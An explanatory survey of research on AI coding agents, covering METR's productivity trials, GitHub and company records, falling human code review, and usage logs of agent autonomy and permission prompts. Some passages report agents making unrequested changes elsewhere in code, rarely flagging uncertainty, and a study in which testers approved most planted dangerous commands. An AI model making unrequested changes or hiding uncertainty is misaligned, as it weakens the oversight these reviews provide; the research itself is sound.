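Becker and colleagues ran a trial for METR in early 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone can read. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

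Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. She split up any that would take more than two hours, so the tasks were about as large as the booking system's subgoals. After she had forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether she could use AI on it. She didn't have to use AI when it was allowed.

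Because the researchers randomised tasks rather than people, nearly every comparison was between a developer's work with AI and the same developer's work without it. They could also adjust for difficulty by using the forecasts. They fitted the equation

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is her forecast without AI. The estimated effect of AI on time is then

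e^β − 1

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). A plain comparison of averages gives 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. This belief probably explains why developers who could have stopped using AI kept using it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

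Like the students who underestimated how long their theses would take, the developers still knew fairly well which tasks would take longest. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. They were therefore better at judging which tasks suited the AI than whether it helped at all.

Becker and colleagues looked for flaws that could have produced the slowdown. They found little sign that developers had submitted worse code with AI and had to fix it later, since the time spent on changes after review differed by only a few minutes, which was not statistically significant. They also found little sign that lack of practice was the cause. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but results did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The result is reasonably solid for these 16 developers, but the sample is too small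 to represent the profession.

### Where the developers' time went

The researchers also watched recordings of the developers' screens and labelled each activity to within about ten seconds. This is the most direct measurement of handoff time in any of the trials. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing instructions, and spent a smaller share of their time than usual writing code and looking things up.

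In a two-hour task, those percentages come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 minutes of waiting. The reviewing time is close to the 10 minutes of checking assumed for each subgoal of the booking system. However, the AI wrote only part of the code, so checking an hour's worth of its work took more than 9% of an hour. The developer also waited at her desk for the AI, whereas in the booking system finished work waits for the planner. The trial therefore provides no evidence about results that sit unread overnight.

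Handoffs alone do not explain why AI made the developers slower. Under the time formula, a two-hour subgoal should take only 27 minutes, including the handoff. But that estimate holds only if the AI worker succeeds, and these developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code himself.

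Ord's half-life model similarly predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete a two-hour task only about a quarter of the time. At 27 minutes per attempt, a success would take about 110 minutes on average, which is hardly faster than doing the work by hand. The two-hour tasks may have been too large for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do alone.

Developers also had knowledge that the AI lacked. One said that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software, and that such things were very hard to convey to a model. Becker and colleagues think this unwritten knowledge contributed to the slowdown. In this trial the person giving the instructions had the local facts, whereas Hayek's planner lacks local facts that the worker has.

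Human planning itself accounts for little of the 19% slowdown. An AI system that chose its own steps would have made many of the same errors and had no more information about the project's history, and a careful developer would still have read its code. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on several of the same projects. The agents often got the main function right but left out documentation and important tests. So in early 2025, letting agents work alone would have saved developers time but produced work that the projects could not accept without changes.

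### METR's follow-up with newer agents

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again randomised one by one. METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

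Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The estimate for the original developers moved from 19% longer to 18% shorter, a large but uncertain change, though *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of productivity research, describes the estimate as essentially unchanged.

METR believes the real savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

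Randomisation cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her an hour without AI. AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six, so it would save her 20% of her time overall. If she keeps three of those four out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 7%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. METR calls the new data "very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect had grown. The direction of the bias is fairly clear, but nobody can work out its size from the trial alone.

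Agents caused a different measurement problem because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes and the developer spends another 20 instructing it and checking the result. The task takes an hour to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A trial that records the hour misses the gain in throughput, while recording the 20 minutes hides the delay. When several agents run at once, developers may not know which figure to report.

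METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials that assign everyone the same tasks. It could also randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for all tasks or none. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join.

A smaller study bears more directly on how to divide up the work. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes Microsoft research in which 19 developers used an agent on 33 real programming tasks and solved about half of them. Developers who worked with the agent step by step did better than those who gave it the whole task at once. This favours smaller subgoals, at least with the agents of 2025. But the developers chose how to work, and those who went step by step may also have been more careful in other ways.

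### Why the trials disagree

The experiments of Cui and colleagues found a gain, while METR's first trial found a loss, even though METR's developers had newer and stronger models. The difference must therefore come from the people, the work or the measurements.

Experience probably explains part of this. In METR's first trial, developers lost more time on tasks they already knew how to do, while several said AI helped with unfamiliar ones. One estimated that it had saved him three hours on a feature he had never used before. Less experienced developers also gained more in the company experiments. This complicates the human-planned arrangement, because the people best qualified to choose subgoals may gain the least from handing them to AI.

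The size of the surrounding project matters as well as the size of the task. A change to a project with a million lines of code can break a distant part of it, a risk that doesn't arise with a new web server because there is no existing code to break. One developer in METR's first trial lost time finding and removing strange changes that the AI had made elsewhere in the code. The booking system starts as a new project, so its early subgoals should resemble the task that Peng and colleagues set. By the twentieth subgoal, the worker has to fit its code into the code already written for the earlier ones.

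The outcome measures differ too. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each, which makes the result of Cui and colleagues look similar to Google's, but only if the tasks stay the same size. METR fixed its list of tasks before randomising them, which prevented developers from splitting them up afterwards. Developers could still do more within each task, and they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, although this difference could easily be chance. None of these measures shows how much finished software reaches users. Production records are better evidence of that.

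Measuring time on a fixed task also leaves out work that a developer would not otherwise have attempted. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. In the month when they first used Claude Code, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. Developers may have adopted the agent because they were starting a project in a new language, so it may not have caused the whole increase. Still, a planner who can direct work in a language she does not write has gained an ability that comparisons of completion times do not measure.

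Newer models are a more plausible explanation for the change between METR's two trials, since ten people took part in both. But their tasks, pay and willingness to work without AI also changed. Models have improved a lot since late 2025, so neither trial gives a good estimate of how much time AI saves a developer now.

### What planners may stop learning

Even if AI saves time today, a planner who never does the work may plan worse later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested an early step in this process. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, to complete two short tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

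The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and solving those errors probably taught them how the library worked.

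AI did not save a significant amount of time, even though the work was unfamiliar. Some people spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The comparison may slightly understate the saving, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished. How people used the assistant seemed to make a large difference:

| How people used AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
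|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Still, the people in the first row, who finished fastest and learned little, worked most like a planner who hands over a subgoal and accepts the result.

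This matters because a human planner relies on skills that the arrangement gives her few chances to practise. If those skills fade over the years, her plans will deliver a smaller share of the possible value (the q in V × q × e), even as her AI workers improve. People at a firm with an AI planner would also learn less, but the firm's plans would depend less on their skills.

The experiment is only indirect evidence that this happens. It lasted about an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards, and measured how well people learned something new rather than whether experienced developers forget what they know. The quiz covered reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, which a planner needs, but participants didn't have to choose or order subgoals. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, though they expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less participation.

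Other studies suggest that the effect depends on whether people still do the practice themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication with feedback from an AI system, and most measures of their skill improved by about one standard deviation. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, although weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask.

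Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill for most users, but not for those linked to elite programming contests. The study was observational, and people who qualify for such contests may already be good at using AI without letting it replace their practice.

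A planner could protect her skills by doing some of the work herself. Writing one of the booking system's 20 subgoals by hand would take her two hours instead of 27 minutes, and the whole project would take about 10.5 hours instead of 9. Asking the worker to explain its code might take less time, as it did for some of Shen and Tamkin's participants. Nobody has tested whether either habit keeps people good at planning over several years.

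## Production records from software firms and open-source projects

The randomised trials timed developers on single tasks. Before the clinics can use their booking system, somebody also has to check its parts, join them together and release it. Records from software firms and public projects cover these later stages. In almost all of these records, people still decided what to build, but the records contain much more about reviewing code than about planning it.

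### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three kinds of AI tool. *Autocomplete* suggests code as the developer types. A *sync agent*, such as Claude Code running on her computer, edits files while she works alongside it. An *async agent*, such as the version of OpenAI's Codex that runs remotely, takes a task and works alone until it finishes. The booking system's worker is closest to an async agent, because it completes a whole subgoal before the planner looks at the result.

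The researchers used a *matched event study*. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier, because many developers who seemed to be working without AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. They then measured each person's weekly output relative to their own earlier average. Suppose an adopter went from 10 *commits* (sets of related code changes saved together) a week to 22, while her match went from 10 to 11. The estimated effect would be 120% minus 10%, or 110%.

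These were the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Adding up each row gives the study's headline cumulative gains of about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The 30% leaves out async agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. The comparable gain in commits, from autocomplete and sync agents alone, is about 140%. The sums also combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers increased its commits by 180%.

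The 741% increase in code came from sync agents, which developers supervise as they work. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, wrongly attributes it to autonomous agents.

The percentages are averages across developers, so each developer's percentage gain counts equally, however many commits they make. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. With sync agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter 62%.

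The release figures also cover only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters, because a developer who had released nothing before has no baseline for a percentage increase. If the developers included were busier than the rest, they would have gained less at every stage, which would exaggerate the drop from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues found a similar drop among developers with different levels of activity, so this probably explains only part of it. Release counts also ignore the size of each release, so a developer who puts twice as many features into the same number of releases seems to have gained nothing.

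### A model of the steps between code and release

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model that has one layer for each row of the table. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with further effort, such as reviewing code, coordinating with colleagues or making design decisions. The output of layer s is

yₛ = [α × yₛ₋₁^ρ + (1 − α) × eₛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here yₛ₋₁ is the output of the layer below, eₛ is the effort at this layer, and α sets their relative weights. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is near zero, the scarcer input limits output, but when σ is large, extra code can make up for scarce review.

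AI can contribute effort in two ways. It can make a person's own effort more productive, as autocomplete does. It can also do the work itself and leave the person to review it, in which case the useful effort is

min(a, φ × h)

where a is the amount the AI system produces, h is the time she spends reviewing, and φ is how much she can review per hour. If an agent submits 20 pull requests a day and she can check six, the project gains six.

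Now suppose a tool multiplies the output of one layer by A, while the effort at the next layer stays the same. The next layer's output is then multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the weight of the lower layer's output before the change. From the results for autocomplete, the researchers estimated that σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

In a simple case with two equally weighted inputs, code and human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. That is also about the most that extra code can add, because A^(−3) shrinks to zero as code grows and leaves (½)^(−1/3), or 1.26. Under Amdahl's law, output would double if half of the work took no time. The model's limit is lower because it keeps the human effort at each layer fixed. In practice, a developer who writes code faster can spend the time she saves on reviewing,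 so the 26% is best read as a short-run figure.

The estimated value of θ was 0.75 rather than one half, which raises the limit for a single layer to 59%. But a gain in code has to pass through five further layers before it reaches a release. Starting from the measured increase in lines of code, the formula gives these results:

| | Autocomplete, model | Autocomplete, measured | Sync agents, model | Sync agents, measured |
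|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% | +58% | +187% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +20% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Sync agents raised them by more than that, probably because they also help with later steps, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. Gains made nearer the release have fewer layers to pass through, so a modest improvement in testing could raise releases more than a huge improvement in writing code.

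The good fit for autocomplete is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose two numbers to match five results and assumed that every layer works the same way. They call the exercise suggestive. The model also has no separate term for planning, so the elasticity of 0.25 doesn't measure how much a human planner holds back AI workers. Much of the human effort would remain even if an AI system chose the subgoals, because people would still review and release the code.

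### Why adopters may have been about to do more anyway

Developers matched on past activity may still have different plans. A developer who wins a contract on Monday and installs Claude Code on Tuesday would write more code that month even without the tool, but her earlier record may look just like her match's.

Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI to estimate how much of the gain could come from adopters being busier. People who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had a burst of activity but no clear lasting gain. People who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, were still making 23% more commits after 20 weeks. If that whole increase came from being busier, and sync-agent adopters were equally busy, the gain from sync agents would fall from 109% to 86%. Busyness is therefore unlikely to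 explain the whole gain, but people who adopt an AI agent may have bigger plans than people who adopt Docker.

The estimated 36% increase in commits from autocomplete is also close to the 26% increase in tasks that Cui and colleagues found in their randomised experiments. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments were too imprecise to test the estimate strictly, and they did not cover agents.

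The working paper has not been peer-reviewed. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied some of the data and pays Demirer and Musolff as research consultants. The study covers only public projects, where a developer can often decide alone when to publish, while in a company several people may have to agree.

### Features at 500 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral students in economics at Harvard, studied 100,000 engineers at 500 firms using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. According to Jellyfish's summary of a preliminary version of their paper, engineers coded faster and code quality did not seem to suffer, but firms did not ship significantly more features or move towards more valuable work.

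A non-significant result does not rule out a modest gain, and firms may have needed more time to adapt. Jellyfish also suggests that many firms gave AI low-risk work, such as fixing old bugs, which would not produce new features however well AI did it. The possible bottlenecks it lists include two planning tasks, gathering requirements and making design decisions, as well as review, testing and deployment. The summary does not show how much of the delay each one caused.

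In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton answer "maybe not". If they are right, AI has not yet given engineers much extra time to plan.

In an analysis with OpenAI, Jellyfish estimated that engineers produce 1.36 pull requests each at firms that don't use AI and 2.90 at firms where everyone uses it on every coding day. These are correlations across firms, and firms that use AI heavily may differ in many other ways.

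### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one such increase from the start. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company let them use as much AI as they wanted. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, an active developer opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

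AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. These methods may understate an effect that grows with use. But developers who are getting more done also use AI more, so the growth doesn't prove that practice with AI made them more productive.

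The engineers do not seem to have split their pull requests to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests. The number for features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. The growth in features is encouraging, but the growth in bug fixes is ambiguous because the new code may have created some of the bugs.

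Standard measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But because there were also twice as many pull requests, the number left unmerged rose from about 2 per developer each month to nearly 7. Neither the revert rate nor the merge rate reflects outages or code that is hard to maintain, and a reviewer who looks less closely may approve faults that surface only years later.

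Review changed much more:

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. If the company had required written comments on the same 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had kept to their usual pace, it could have handled only about 1.5 times the original volume instead of 3.1 times. The difference is a rough estimate of how much stricter human review would have reduced throughput. It doesn't measure the throughput lost to human planning,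 since people at this company still chose the work.

The company's results conflict less with those of Demirer and colleagues than the headlines suggest. The pull-request row of their table adds up to an increase of about 150%, more than the company achieved. The gains on GitHub were smallest for releases, which He and colleagues did not count. A pull request labelled as a feature may also be only a small part of what a customer, or Chen and Stratton, would call a feature.

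The two studies differ more on why the gains grow. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so Demirer and colleagues mainly credit better models. At the software company, output rose with each developer's accumulated use of the tools, but that use grew in the same months that the models improved, so He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. If practice matters most, a new human planner would probably take months to become good at directing AI workers.

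### Planning, review, integration or demand?

The planner of the booking system could tell what was holding her project back by where work piled up. If she reviewed too slowly, finished pull requests would wait for her. If she planned too slowly, her workers would have nothing to do. If the parts were hard to fit together, approved code would wait for a release. And if demand was the problem, the clinics would receive features that nobody used.

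Review capacity was clearly strained at the company with the doubling target. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging. The company's developers found enough tasks to double their output, so a shortage of tasks was not the main limit. The doubled output doesn't show that they chose the right tasks, because a bad plan can also keep developers busy.

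Integration seems to matter too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in the company's newer projects but by only 12% in those begun before 2022, where the gain was not statistically significant. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites CircleCI data on 28 million runs of automated builds and tests. Developers were very active on separate copies of their programs, but the rate at which changes reached the main versions was flat or falling.

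Four software marketplaces provide some evidence about demand. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

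The additional apps may have been poor, or people may only have time to discover so many. Poor planning would produce the same pattern if developers could build apps more easily but were no better at working out what people wanted. An AI planner would help only if it were better than people at that, and these figures don't compare human and AI planners.

Marketplaces also leave out software that people build for themselves. If the clinics built their own booking system, it would never appear in an app store, however many patients used it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey of organisations in which 32% of respondents said theirs had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The answers do not show how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked well.

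Firms may also loosen these limits over time. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* asks whether the gains shrink because of something fundamental about software or because firms have not yet adapted. Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer leans towards the second explanation and suggests making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages. The records don't show which explanation is right, because they end little more than a year after firms began using agents.

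### Are people reviewing less?

Studies of public projects disagree about whether human review is disappearing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 people merged more than half of agent-written pull requests without human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less review where there were more signs of automation. It covers 224 organisations with AI projects and counts only reviews by someone other than the author. Among a heavily automated group that it calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Across all contributors, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points,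 but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

Evidence on the effort per review is also unclear. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. At the company with the doubling target, AI-generated code received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds.

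Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers classify the person who gave the agent its task. People review agent-written code more often than human-written code if she counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if she counts as the author. The planner of the booking system is in this position. She did not write the code, so she can review it independently, but she may miss mistakes that came from her own instructions.

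### Should agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that firms should stop requiring people to review most code. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on it, and their colleagues often wait more than a day for a response. An agent can read the whole program, run the tests and repair a fault at any hour. He argues that people reviewing AI-written code tend to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives false assurance. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

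The records of the company with the doubling target partly support Monperrus, since people there reviewed a much smaller share of pull requests and the share of reverts did not rise. But people approved about half of all pull requests without comment before the mandate, so AI did not create the habit. Monperrus also offers no new experiment. Much of his evidence comes from benchmarks in which agents fix problems that somebody has already described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has mentioned. An AI reviewer that compares the booking system with its specification would not flag the missing cancellations.

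Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a fault and may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss one fault in five and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in 25 gets past both. If they always miss the same faults, one in five still gets past both, and the second review adds nothing. He recommends using several different models, requiring them to agree, and training them to admit when they are unsure. This should help, but nobody knows how different the models' mistakes would be on a particular firm's code.

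Reviewing code also teaches people how a program works. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to help analyse 3,100 articles and online discussions, and found that developers disagree about whether AI will weaken this understanding. They theorise that the result depends on the reviewers' expertise and how a team organises its reviews. They have not yet tested this theory, and their sources are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools.

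A firm could give the reviewing to AI and still keep a person as the planner. If AI reviewers saved her the 10 minutes of checking at each handoff and their reviews took no time, she would finish the booking system in just under 6 hours instead of 9. But the worker would then have to satisfy an AI reviewer rather than her, and short-horizon training can be no better than the approval it rewards. She would also know less about the last subgoal when she chose the next one.

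## Usage logs that show how much work people hand over at a time

Records of merged code don't show how long an AI worker ran before a person stepped in, but the usage logs of companies that make coding agents do. Most of these logs concern supervision, recording when people approved, stopped or corrected an agent. A few also show who did the planning.

### How long an agent works between stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, some in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and others through its API, which other firms' software uses to reach its models. For Claude Code, it measures *turns*. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. If the planner of the booking system asks Claude Code to remove the duplicate patients, and the agent works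 for three minutes before asking which record to keep, the turn lasts three minutes.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a rush of new users may have changed the mix of turns, and that people may have returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

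*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, found a similar pattern without using a company's private logs. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers were early adopters, so they may not be typical either.

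The two studies disagree about whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5%. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about another 46%. If these figures are typical, a human planner can't count on the worker to say when it is unsure.

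### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". If Anthropic is right, people who hand over work in small pieces get less output than they could.

The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so something other than the models' abilities must have contributed. Anthropic also studied its own staff and found that Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

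Neither finding shows that any autonomy went unused. Anthropic continually improves the Claude Code software, which could also have lengthened the longest turns. A better agent would succeed more often and need less help, so we would expect the same staff figures even if people had always given Claude Code as much freedom as it could handle. A proper test would be to give the same model the same tasks with fewer interventions and check whether the results got worse.

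Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the 45 minutes of the longest turns is the time the machine runs. If the model worked ten times as fast as a person, it would do seven and a half hours' worth of skilled work in 45 minutes, so the longest turns may already exceed its 50% time horizon. METR's tests also involve no human help and no real consequences. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures are not directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign that people let models do less than they can.

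The median turn supports the claim better. If the agent works at ten times human speed, a 45-second turn covers only seven and a half minutes of skilled human work. The formula for the best subgoal size gives about an hour for a worker with a five-hour horizon, even if each handoff takes one minute. But many short turns weren't meant to be large subgoals. In *SWE-chat*, the most common specific kind of request was for help understanding existing code, and people have no reason to make a quick question longer just to give the agent more autonomy.

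Anthropic has a financial interest in the claim, because it sells the use of its models and agents that run longer use them more. That interest doesn't cast doubt on the turn lengths, which roughly match those in *SWE-chat*, but it is a reason for someone else to test whether people would benefit from handing over more.

### Requests measured in human hours

OpenAI has published a measure closer to subgoal size. For *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read requests to Codex and estimate how long each would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to need an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated to need more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

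A user who makes one eight-hour request and 200 tiny ones counts towards that 25.6%. The figures show how many people have tried handing over a large task, but not how large their usual tasks are or whether Codex completed the tasks it was given. The sample was 0.1% of users with personal accounts who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, calls the estimates directional rather than exact. The Next Web points out that every number comes from OpenAI, which profits from promoting Codex.

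People tended to make their largest request first. The first turn in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain over an hour of human work. Later turns were often narrower refinements, so the median over all turns probably understates how much people hand over when they start a task. This fits research cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Across 11,579 sessions in code editors, developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went, so much of their planning happened in messages that look like corrections.

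In the Codex logs for one week in June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time. Within OpenAI, where staff can use Codex without limit, 28.6% had at least five running at once at some point. Fan-out counts only the workers a person can keep busy, so this peak doesn't measure it. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours in total. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock.

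### From approving each step to watching

When Anthropic did its study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

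Most of this watching is closer to review than planning. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions were to change what they wanted.

People who see permission prompts accept nearly all of them. Flowhat Blog's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's March figure of 93%. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says people stop paying close attention after many prompts, which it calls "approval fatigue".

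A high approval rate could also mean that nearly all the commands are safe. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the result while making the automatic check the default for many customers. It also advertised that business users who adopted the check shipped about 25% more pull requests.

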